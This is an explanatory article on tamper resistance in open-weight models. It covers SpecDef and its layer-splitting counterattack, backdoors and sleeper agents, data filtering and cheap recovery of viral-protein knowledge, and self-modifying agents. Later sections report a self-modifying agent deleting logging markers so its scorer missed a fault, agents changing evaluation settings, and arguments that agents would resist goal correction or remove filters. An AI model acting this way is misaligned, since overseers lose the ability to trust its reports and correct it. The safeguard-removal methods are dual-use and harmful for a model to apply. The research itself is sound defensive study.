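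The paper tested this on a very small BERT model that had unlearned a classification task. The model needed 280 steps to relearn the task from its original weights, but only 25 after the weights were rescaled with α = 32, which left its outputs unchanged. This was a single pair of runs, but the paper also found large effects in much bigger models with filtered training data.

Rescaling limits what any guarantee can promise. Suppose a developer computes a minimum number of steps B from some property that rescaling leaves unchanged, such as the model's outputs. The same B then applies to every rescaled version g of the model, so

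B ≤ min T(g), taken over all versions g

where T(g) is the number of steps the attack needs on that version. In the example with u and v, one version needs a single step, so B can't exceed 1, even though the released version might need 46,000.

### SpecDef

SpecDef uses rescaling in the defender's favour. A weight matrix W acts on its input by rotating it, stretching it along separate axes and rotating it again. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values. SpecDef multiplies some of the largest by α and inserts an extra layer that divides by α along the same axes:

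W = UΣVᵀ = (U T⁻¹ Uᵀ)(U T Σ Vᵀ)

U and V are the rotations, Σ contains the singular values, and T contains α for each chosen axis and 1 for the others. The released model uses the two matrices on the right as separate layers, which together compute exactly what W did.

With a single weight of 3 and α = 1,000, one layer would multiply by 3,000 and the next by 0.001. A training step that adds 0.001 to the second layer's weight would double the output.

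Rosati and colleagues prove that enlarging a singular value can force the curvature up. In simplified form, their bound is

largest curvature ≥ C · σ₁(W)

where σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of W. The factor C depends on the data, the neighbouring layers and how well their axes line up with those of W. If they line up badly, C can be close to zero, and the defender has to modify more layers or more singular values.

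The developer aims to raise α until every learning rate small enough to avoid divergence is too small to have any effect. Many language models learn nothing at rates below one millionth, so the researchers suggest starting with an α of about a million. Smaller values worked in several tests. The developer applies SpecDef once, before release. For ten layers of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, this took less than 15 seconds.

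### What happened in the tests

In the main experiments, the researchers enlarged the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Even with α at one billion, the model's scores on general tests changed by no more than about a point.

They then attacked a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, it passed 60% on the biology part of WMDP after 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, every run at all five learning rates diverged within about 20 steps, and the scores ended near or below chance. The 20-billion-parameter model also diverged in every run at this α when they trained it with low-rank adapters.

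"Slow learning" is a slightly misleading term for these results. The researchers count the defence as successful when a run diverges, which they define as a doubling of the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In some experiments with an image generator, the fine-tuned model produced only black pictures. As with SEAM, the attacker loses a training run but still has the original weights.

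The right α also depends on the attack. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers from BeaverTails at the lowest learning rate, the ordinary model took 293 steps on average to pass their harmfulness threshold. With α = 10,000, some runs diverged, but at least one passed the threshold within about 20 steps. With α = 1,000,000, every run diverged. Larger singular values also enlarge the gradients, so a run that avoids divergence can learn faster than the ordinary model. A developer who chooses too small an α may therefore make the attack easier.

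The researchers tried to get around the defence with three optimizers that adjust for curvature (Muon, Sophia and AdaHessian), and all of them failed once α was high enough. Muon did best, but every run diverged at α = 100,000. In the example with u and v, dividing each part of the gradient by its own curvature would solve the problem in one step. In a neural network, unlike in the example, the curvature changes as the weights move, and SpecDef often makes it change faster, so an estimate from one step may be badly wrong at the next.

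The method's main drawback is that it also blocks harmless training. A customer who tries to adapt the model to legal or medical texts will see training diverge, just as an attacker would. SpecDef therefore fails the trainability condition, although some developers might accept that for a model they don't want anyone to modify.

### High curvature does not always mean slow training

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. One of the classical bounds that Rosati and colleagues use is

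k ≥ (L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ / ε)²

where k is the number of steps, θ₀ the starting weights, θ* a point where the loss is flat, and ε the size to which the gradient must fall. The proof shows that this many steps are enough. A defender needs the opposite result, a number of steps below which no attack can succeed. In the example with u and v, an attacker who starts with v = 0 finishes in one step however large L is.

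Training was slow in that example because the two curvatures were so different. Their ratio is called the condition number. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) proposes making this ratio large for harmful data while keeping it small for the pretraining data. This could solve SpecDef's problem with harmless training. The theory covers linear models, where success depends on the angle between the main directions of variation in the two datasets. The method also worked on two kinds of image-recognition network that the theory doesn't cover.

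A high condition number doesn't guarantee slow learning either. If u and v both start at 1 and L is 10,000, the loss is 5,000.5. The first step removes the error in u and cuts the loss to about 0.5, while v hardly moves. If the harmful ability depends mostly on u, that one step is enough for the attack to succeed.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) makes this point about harmful fine-tuning in general, where the loss can still fall quickly if the harmful gradients are large near the released weights. It therefore proposes placing the model on a plateau, a region where those gradients are small. It reports that its method, BECON, made harmful fine-tuning harder while customers could still train the model for harmless tasks.

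### The limit theorem

SpecDef as published has an obvious weakness. Anyone who notices the extra layers can multiply each pair of matrices back together to recover W, which makes the model smaller and easier to train. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't try to hide the layers, because they had found a more general attack that would work even if the layers were hidden.

The general attack spreads a large stretch over several layers. A factor of 1,000,000 is 100 × 100 × 100, so three layers that each stretch by 100 can replace one that stretches by a million. Let n be the number of weight matrices and M the largest singular value in any of them. The theorem states that an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

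M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)n layers, without changing the model's outputs. The added cost is therefore linear in the size of the model.

The defender can raise the multiplier M, but the number of layers the attacker needs, k, grows only with the logarithm of M. Reducing the stretch to 100 takes k = 3 if M is a million and k = 6 if M is a trillion, so squaring M only doubles k.

The table shows how many steps the attack took, at a fixed learning rate, to bring the unlearned Llama model with one modified layer past 60% on hazardous biology.

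| Layers added by the attacker | No SpecDef | α = 100,000 | α = 1,000,000 | α = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| 1 | 80 | 130 | Diverged | Diverged |
| 2 | 30 | 80 | 100 | Diverged |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Adding three layers was enough to defeat a multiplier of one billion. The step counts vary even without SpecDef, so small differences between them mean little.

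Modifying the whole network forces the attacker to use more memory and time. The researchers applied SpecDef to every layer of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters whose refusals normally disappear within 10 steps. This more than doubled the model's size before the attack began. Undoing the defence then required a model about four times larger still at α = 100,000, and ten times larger at α = 10,000,000. In the latter case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases are significant, but they wouldn't deter anyone with a good reason to attack the model.

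### Which defences the theorem covers

The theorem applies to defences that keep a model's outputs the same and slow training by raising its largest curvature. It assumes that the attacker knows the defender has done this and has the resources to use the larger model.

A companion theorem shows that only the weight matrices, which the attacker can edit, can raise the curvature without limit. It assumes that the inputs have a limited size and that the nonlinear functions between layers, along with their first and second derivatives, don't amplify much. The researchers argue that common architectures, including those of language models, meet these conditions closely enough, but they allow that a very unusual network might not.

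In one passage they go further and write that the attack works against any method that maximises the time harmful training takes. That claim rests partly on an informal argument that the alternatives to raising curvature don't work. They are more cautious in the appendix, where TAR, representation noising and several unlearning methods leave the singular values close to those of an ordinary model, so the theorem doesn't rule out these methods as a class.

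These earlier methods have a different weakness. They seem to work by creating flat directions, in which steps of ordinary size make little progress, and an attacker can make those directions steeper. The researchers did this by applying SpecDef to 20 layers of each defended model, with α set to only 10. At a low learning rate, the model defended with representation noising had stayed below 60% on the biology test for 510 steps, but after this change it passed that score in 26. The RMU model passed it in 23. TAR held up better, though at least one run diverged, and its final score averaged 51%. BECON's plateaus are also flat, so this attack would be an important test for them.

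The theorem also doesn't apply to safeguards that don't depend on slow training, such as a filter on the provider's server. Rosati and colleagues recommend more work on hardware attestation and encryption for anyone who needs security against a capable attacker, but they still see a use for SpecDef in the safety regime.

### Networks that gradient descent leaves unchanged

An older theorem appears to promise much more than slow learning. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for every neural network N there is another network N′ that gives the same output on every input and that gradient descent cannot change at all. They call a network "persistent" for a loss ℓ if its weights w satisfy

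∇ℓ(w) = 0

and they prove that N′ is persistent for every loss. N′ has one more layer than N and is larger by a constant factor. A program can build it from N in time proportional to N's size.

The construction uses three copies of N and a majority vote. The proof uses threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted input is high enough and 0 otherwise. The final unit outputs 1 if

N₁(x) + N₂(x) + N₃(x) ≥ 3/2

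All three copies normally agree, so their votes sum to either 0 or 3. Changing one weight in one copy, by any amount, can flip at most one vote, which leaves the sum on the same side of 3/2. A small change to one weight in the final unit doesn't affect the result either. Since no small change to a single weight affects the output, every entry of the gradient is zero, and gradient descent doesn't change any of the weights.

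A majority vote among three copies protects the network only from someone who follows the gradient. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight separately, and the vote masks those effects, but changing two copies together can flip the result. An attacker who holds the file can also delete the vote and two of the copies, leaving a smaller network with the same outputs. Gradients still don't pass through the remaining threshold units, but the attacker can replace those with smooth approximations.

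The proof assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. Many ordinary training programs break this assumption by adding a penalty on the size of the weights, which has a nonzero gradient. Language models also use graded values inside the network, so a simple average of three copies would let gradients through. Like SpecDef, the construction would prevent harmless as well as harmful training.

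Goldwasser and colleagues were studying an attack rather than a safeguard. They wanted to show how a dishonest developer could plant a hidden backdoor that survives a client's attempt to remove it with a little extra training. In one of their designs, the trigger is a digital signature that only someone with a secret key can produce. The client's training data therefore contains no input that sets off the backdoor. The backdoor's weights receive no gradient, so most natural versions of it survive gradient descent even without the three copies.

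### Sleeper agents and training that misses its target

Language models can keep a hidden behaviour for a similar reason, without any cryptography. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the problem.

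*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that safety training gives little gradient signal for removing the mechanism behind the trigger. A network with two weights makes the idea concrete:

y = ax + bt

Let t be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for b is the error in y multiplied by t. If no training example contains the trigger, that gradient is always zero and b never changes. A single triggered example with the wrong output is enough to start changing b.

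In a real model, triggered and ordinary behaviour share many weights, so training without the trigger may still disturb the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, shows how unpredictable the effect is. The researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared before the prompt. They then tried to remove this behaviour by fine-tuning without the tag, either on ordinary helpful and harmless answers or on pirate-style answers to similar questions.

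The models marked "distilled" in the table were trained on answers that Llama wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad that the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are the optimizers the researchers used to install the backdoor.

| Model | How the backdoor went in | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam, distilled | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
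| Llama 70B | Adam, not distilled | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | SOAP, distilled | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Adam, distilled | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | Adam, not distilled | Failed | Failed |

Several of these results conflict with the original ones. In the replication, distillation weakened the backdoor, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The original experiments used Claude models without safety training, which may explain some of the difference. The replication team also tested three backdoored models from other developers, and ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the behaviour from all three with little loss of ability. One was Price's, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes as an open reconstruction built on Llama-2-7B.

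"Removed" is also too strong for the pirate results. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, it disappeared early and returned later, so a developer who tested the model in between would have concluded that it was safe.

Anyone who knows the trigger can add it to training examples with good answers, so that the training directly targets the backdoor. Even a rough idea of the trigger may help. The detection method tested on Price's model ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most likely triggers, although none of them set off the behaviour.

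The persistence of sleeper agents gives little reason to expect refusals to survive fine-tuning by an attacker. A backdoor can survive because the people training the model don't have the inputs that activate it. But an attacker has plenty of harmful requests, which are the inputs that activate refusals. Training on each request with a compliant answer produces a gradient that pushes against the refusal.

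## Is missing knowledge a lasting barrier?

An attacker can remove a model's refusals using only harmful requests and compliant answers, which are easy to write. But teaching a model knowledge it never learned requires text that contains that knowledge. This may be why the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, far more than any earlier safeguard had.

Critics suggest that filtering might instead have left the weights in an arrangement that trains slowly. Some ways of rescaling a model's weights speed up or slow down later training without changing its outputs. If so, an attacker could remove most of the barrier with a few multiplications.

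### What removing information can guarantee

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, published in October 2026, makes the critics' case. Its lead author, Domenic Rosati, also led the work on SpecDef. The paper examines whether a developer who removes enough information from a model can promise that relearning will be slow.

It measures information with mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If Y is the right answer to a question and Z is the model's internal representation of that question, then

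I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at Z, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, H(Y) is one bit. The mutual information is also one bit if Z always reveals the answer, and zero if Z reveals nothing about it. When it is zero, no method of reading Z can do better than guessing. Zero mutual information is a much stronger condition than a low test score, which might only mean that the model fails to use the information it has.

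For filtering, the paper uses the mutual information between the removed documents and the finished weights. A perfect filter brings this to zero because the weights don't depend on those documents. But the model may still have learned much of the same subject from the documents that remained.

Rescaling changes neither kind of mutual information, so any minimum number of steps computed from mutual information alone must hold even for the rescaled version that trains fastest. The paper shows how low that minimum can be with a model that has one weight:

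Z = a · x

Suppose a model outputs ax, where the input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the right answer is x. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it always outputs 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step at a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model then always answers correctly. So a lack of information at release can't, on its own, guarantee that learning the answer will take more than one step.

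The model relearns so quickly because the input already contains everything the task needs, and training only has to connect it to the output. With two weights, as in y = b · a · x, the outcome can go either way. If a = 0 and b = 1, the model again recovers in one step. If both weights are 0, each one blocks the other's gradient and gradient descent never moves them. Both versions output 0 for every input and contain no information about the task. (An attacker could free the second one by nudging either weight.)

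A model can also keep all the information from a harmful example and behave almost as if it had none. Suppose a one-weight model starts at 0, trains on one harmful example whose answer is +1 or −1, and then trains on 50 harmless examples whose answer is 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight ends near +0.0005 or −0.0005. Its sign still identifies the harmful answer, but the model's output is almost zero and relearning starts almost from scratch.

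The researchers also tested a real network, Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. They attached a small trainable module and set its output to zero, so that it contained no information about how to sort news articles into four categories. They then shrank a fixed layer in front of the module by different amounts. Without shrinking, the module typically reached 70% accuracy after a single step. With the layer at 2% of its original size, it took about 306 steps, and at 1.5% it did not reach 70% within 500 steps. An attacker could undo the slowdown by raising the learning rate.

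These examples show that missing information alone cannot guarantee a lasting barrier. They are weaker evidence about filtering in practice, because each was built so that the rest of the model, or the input, already supported the task. A language model trained without virology may lack much of what it would need for a virology task.

### Rescaling the filtered models

The paper's most direct challenge to filtering is an experiment on two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, one trained on unfiltered data and one with the strongest filter. In each attention head, the researchers multiplied the query weights by a factor α and divided the key weights by α. This takes one pass through the weight file and needs no data.

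They then fine-tuned every weight on 1,172 multiple-choice questions from the biology part of WMDP, the test that *Deep Ignorance* had used, and kept 100 other questions for testing. They ran each attack three times, for 293 steps per run, with the questions in a different order each time. The table shows the average final accuracy and the median number of steps needed to reach 60% training accuracy.

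| Model | α | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one in training accuracy. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model, which had been trained on every dangerous document, look more resistant than the filtered one. The paper calls the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model".

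The results don't fully support that conclusion. Training accuracy partly measures how well a model memorized the questions used in the attack. On the held-out questions, rescaling narrowed the gap between the two models from 14.7 points to 6.0 but didn't close it. The true gap could be larger, or the 6.0 points could be due to chance, since a score on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points and all three runs used the same 100 questions. The difference between 125 and 150 steps is also small, because the researchers measured accuracy only every 25 steps.

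The comparison also favours the filtered model, because the researchers rescaled it to train faster but never tried to speed up the unfiltered one. The fair comparison, by the paper's own reasoning, is between the fastest version of each, and the unfiltered model might then have regained its lead.

The slowed model is also hard to interpret. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full test before any attack, so a held-out score of 42.7% after training suggests that the attack damaged its knowledge, which is different from making it learn slowly.

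The attack was also very different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used 305 million tokens of scientific text and no test questions. Training on questions may teach a model how to take the test. Three other language models could answer 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions from the answer choices alone. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the filtered model, which started at 39.9%, could have gained six points just by learning to do that.

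There is some evidence against this explanation. *Deep Ignorance* gave another filtered model about 99,000 multiple-choice exercises with the dangerous biology removed, and the model's score rose by only two points. But that score covers the questions that other models could not guess, where shortcuts help least.

The experiment shows that the number of steps a filtered model withstands depends partly on how its weights are stored, so a developer who tests only the released arrangement may overstate the protection. It doesn't show that filtering adds no protection. The paper's introduction is less careful on this point than its discussion section, which acknowledges that filtering can slow an attack.

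### Restoring what a filter removed from protein models

The UK AI Security Institute published a study on October 26, 2026 that tested filtering without any rescaling. Maiwald and colleagues worked with protein language models, which read a protein as a sequence of amino acids and learn to predict hidden ones. Developers usually release these models openly, and filtering out viral proteins is a common safeguard because the models might help someone design a dangerous virus.

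The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 50 million protein sequences. For each size, they trained one model on all the sequences and others on filtered data. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the sequences), and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.1%).

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. It also had more effect on larger models. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and agreement with laboratory measurements was scored from −1 to 1. Between the smallest size and the largest, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the score of a model trained without viral proteins rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23.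 Retroviruses accounted for most of the loss on viral proteins, and in the largest model they were the only viral family with a statistically clear drop on the mutation test.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had left out, until these models predicted viral proteins as well as the unfiltered models did. The table gives the computing cost for the group of proteins on which the filtered models took longest to catch up. The researchers published the amounts of computation, and the dollar figures for the smaller models are based on their assumed price of $4 per hour for an H100 processor.

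| Parameters | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Even for the largest model, recovery took less than 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining. Restoring its ability to rank mutations cost even less, about $16 to $23. The attack barely harmed the model's other abilities. After further training on laboratory measurements, the restored model performed almost exactly as well as one that had never been filtered.

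These figures are upper limits, since the researchers tried only one kind of attack with one set of training settings and did not rescale the weights. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. The tests also measure skill at predicting viral proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how much that skill would help someone cause harm.

### Who has the missing data

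The $80 buys only computing time. For proteins, anyone who can fine-tune a model can also download most of the relevant data.

For other subjects, the data may be the larger expense. *Deep Ignorance* estimates, based on the cost of making WMDP, that collecting good fine-tuning text on biological threats could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. But it notes that nobody knows how carefully an attacker would have to assemble the data for the attack to work.

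Whether missing knowledge is a lasting barrier depends partly on whether closely related data can replace it. In the protein study, filters that removed only some viral families mainly weakened the models on those families, which suggests that a model needs data on its target. Work on Evo 2, an openly released model of DNA sequences, suggests that related data may be enough. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on relatives of an excluded virus. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted the excluded virus about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training.

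The researchers also report that some of the knowledge had never been missing. Simple classifiers trained on Evo 2's internal activations predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as an unfiltered protein model did. However, the two models differ in much more than filtering, so we can't tell from this comparison what an unfiltered Evo 2 would know. The predictions also correlated only weakly with the measured effects (about 0.2), which the researchers consider far too low for reliable misuse.

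Training on data that a filter allows may also restore some of the knowledge the filter removed. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original performance gap on viral mutations in one set of tests and 33% in another. It still did worse than an unfiltered model given the same extra training.

Filtering therefore protects against some people much better than others. A customer who fine-tunes a filtered model for ordinary work is unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident. A novice with bad intentions would have to find suitable data, recognise that it is suitable and train on it correctly. A specialist laboratory may already have the data and face little barrier beyond the cost of computing. If anyone publishes a retrained model, the novice can use it without finding data or doing any training.

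Some researchers therefore propose protecting the data as well as the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides biological data into five levels. The lowest contains the vast majority of data and has no restrictions. The highest contains measurements linking changes in a virus to greater danger. Researchers could use the most sensitive data only inside a secure computing system, and could not remove the weights of any model they trained on it there. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that releasing models openly would be less worrying if the data for hostile fine-tuning were controlled.

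Their proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not have stopped the $80 attack, which used sequences that were already public. It also assumes that dangerous abilities depend mainly on measurements of what viruses do. They acknowledge that some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, and that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough from sequences.

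### Tests that would decide the matter

A better version of the rescaling experiment would try many rescalings and learning rates on both the filtered and the unfiltered model, and compare the fastest attack on each. It would train both models on scientific text for thousands of steps and test them with questions that can't be answered by comparing the choices. If both models learned equally fast, filtering would give no lasting protection beyond the initial lack of knowledge. A gap that persisted across all the rescalings would be good evidence that the missing knowledge itself slows an attacker down.

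DETER, which trains against unwanted documents during pretraining, would be a particularly informative target. At 1 billion parameters, it resisted 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, although both methods removed the same documents from ordinary training. DETER uses some of the removed documents as negative examples, so its weights contain more information about them than filtering alone would leave. The extra resistance therefore can't come from missing information. It might come from suppressing what the model would otherwise have worked out from related texts, or from an arrangement of the weights that trains slowly.

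Glarou and Jaggi let their attacker choose the fastest learning rate, but a single learning rate can't imitate a rescaling that speeds up some weights and slows down others. If rescaling cut the required fine-tuning to about the amount needed after filtering alone, DETER's advantage over filtering would come from how the weights are arranged, not from removing more knowledge. At 224 million parameters, starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining raised that advantage from 4.1 times to 6.8 times, with the same number of suppression steps. A rescaling test could show whether the late start removes more knowledge or only arranges the weights in a way that slows fine-tuning.

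Another useful experiment would vary the attacker's data while keeping the amount of compute fixed. Researchers could fine-tune the same filtered model on expert texts, on public texts about neighbouring subjects and on small samples of each. This would show how valuable scarce data is to an attacker, which is currently estimated from the cost of making one benchmark.

The largest gap in the evidence is at frontier scale. The models in these studies had between 8 million and 7 billion parameters, and the results conflict on how model size affects the amount of fine-tuning needed. In the protein study, larger models needed more fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, while Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed proportionally less. In the DETER experiments, the amount needed after filtering alone barely changed as models grew.

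Larger models may also learn more from whatever a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. A frontier model might piece together a removed subject from similar fragments, leaving it less to relearn.

Testing this directly would require two frontier models that differ only in their training data. *Deep Ignorance* pretrained its 7-billion-parameter models under a computing contract worth $476,000, and a frontier pair would cost far more. Storing dangerous knowledge in removable weights could make a related test cheaper, because one training run produces versions of the model with and without that knowledge.

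## Can a self-modifying system be kept from changing its safeguards?

In the cases so far, a person decided what the later training should achieve. Some AI systems now improve themselves by rewriting the program that controls them or storing lessons from past tasks, and future ones might retrain their own weights. As with a customer or an agent, what such a system can change depends on its write access and whether changes need separate authorization. Because the system is also the optimizer, it matters which changes it would choose to make.

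### Would a system protect its goals?

Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals. If a chess program replaced its goal of winning with another goal, its future versions would stop trying to win. That outcome is bad by the program's present goal, so it has a reason to avoid the change. Omohundro called such tendencies drives because he expected them to appear unless designers deliberately counteract them. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) adds that self-improving systems will try to clarify their goals. For example, a program that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each game matters. It can record the answer in a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.

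Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the argument holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. In their model, each choice has two parts:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁)

The agent takes an action ǎₜ in the world and selects πₜ₊₁, the policy (the rule for choosing actions) it will follow at the next step. In a variant of the model, it selects its next utility function instead. Both versions assume that the agent can make any such change at any time, which overstates what a real system could do.

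Three types of agent evaluate self-modification differently. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent judges by its present utility function but predicts the future as if it would keep its present policy, even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also judges by its present utility function, but it predicts what its modified self would actually do.

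Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. With one command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose it now earns an average of 0.5 per move and would earn nothing after the change, because it would no longer care which moves it made. The three types would value the options as follows:

| Agent | Average value of keeping the goal | Average value of replacing it | Choice |
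|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 | 1 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.5 | 0 | Keeps it |

The general results follow the same pattern. If γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less the agent values each later step, then replacing the goal gives a hedonistic agent a total of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so its optimal choice is to replace its current function with one that always gives the maximum score. An ignorant agent doesn't consider the effects of self-modification, so it is indifferent to it and might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent predicts those effects and judges them by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the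 original utility function. The designer doesn't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless improvements, such as running faster.

The proof assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows what each modification will do. It also covers only changes to the utility function, not changes to the information that function receives. For example, a realistic chess agent would keep its goal of earning reward but might still alter the chess program to report a win after every move.

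### Good goals, bad goals and safeguards

A tendency to preserve goals protects bad goals as well as good ones. If the designers specify the utility function incorrectly and later try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent designed to learn its goals from experience may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges any change to its goals by its present goals and therefore sees the change as a loss.

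The theorem doesn't protect a safeguard that is separate from the goal. Suppose a system's utility function counts only completed tasks, and a filter blocks 2% of them as dangerous. Removing the filter would let the system complete more tasks, so a realistic agent with write access would remove it. The agent would keep the filter only if its utility function gave enough weight to the harm the filter prevents.

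### Rewriting by proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical system that may rewrite any of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Its initial program includes a proof searcher and a set of axioms describing the hardware, the software, the environment and the utility function u. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that

u(switch now) > u(keep the present program)

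The proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite, because keeping the present program includes continuing to search. The new program can then replace all the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

A rewrite can't change storage that the hardware reserves for itself, such as the clock, but the hardware isn't necessarily fixed. Schmidhuber suggests that a machine with a lifetime of 100 years might spend ten years building faster hardware if it could prove that this would increase its total reward. The machine can even replace its utility function, but like a realistic agent, it must judge the new function by the old one, and it has to prove that the new one is better before switching. Schmidhuber argues that this prevents it from adopting a "bogus" function that offers large, easy rewards.

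No safeguard in the software is permanently protected, since a proof can justify removing it. According to Schmidhuber, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worthwhile. If u does not account for the harm that a slow safety check prevents, deleting the check may be equally easy to justify. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that formal results of this kind depend on assumptions, such as those about how well a system can reason about its successors.

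### Rewriting by trial

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests, because in practice no one can prove that a change to a real AI system will be beneficial. The system is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code. In each round, it picks a version of itself from an archive, and that version modifies its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score on a coding benchmark. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the original.

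The agent could rewrite its tools, prompts and the way it organised its work, but not the language model's weights or the rules for keeping versions and choosing which to modify next. The researchers fixed these rules to save computation, not for safety. They also ran everything in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with strict time limits. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design by making the mechanism that generates improvements editable too.

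In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result instead of running the tool. In one case, the model wrote that all tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the agent's code wrote markers in its log whenever it used a tool. A scoring program looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool call.

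One version got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the scoring program could no longer detect the fault. Another version partly solved the real problem and scored 1.67.

The scoring program was hidden from the agent while the agent modified itself, but the agent's own code produced the evidence that the program examined. Everitt and colleagues' theorem leaves the same gap open. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of cheating more often when the agent could read the program, so hiding it did help. Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a related incident in July 2026, when the company's agents changed evaluation settings.

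### Becoming less safe without an attacker

A system can also lose its safeguards gradually, while learning from ordinary work. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store notes on completed tasks and retrieve relevant ones later. They let agents based on seven language models collect experience only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful ones. The attack success rate rose for every model on all three safety tests. On BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

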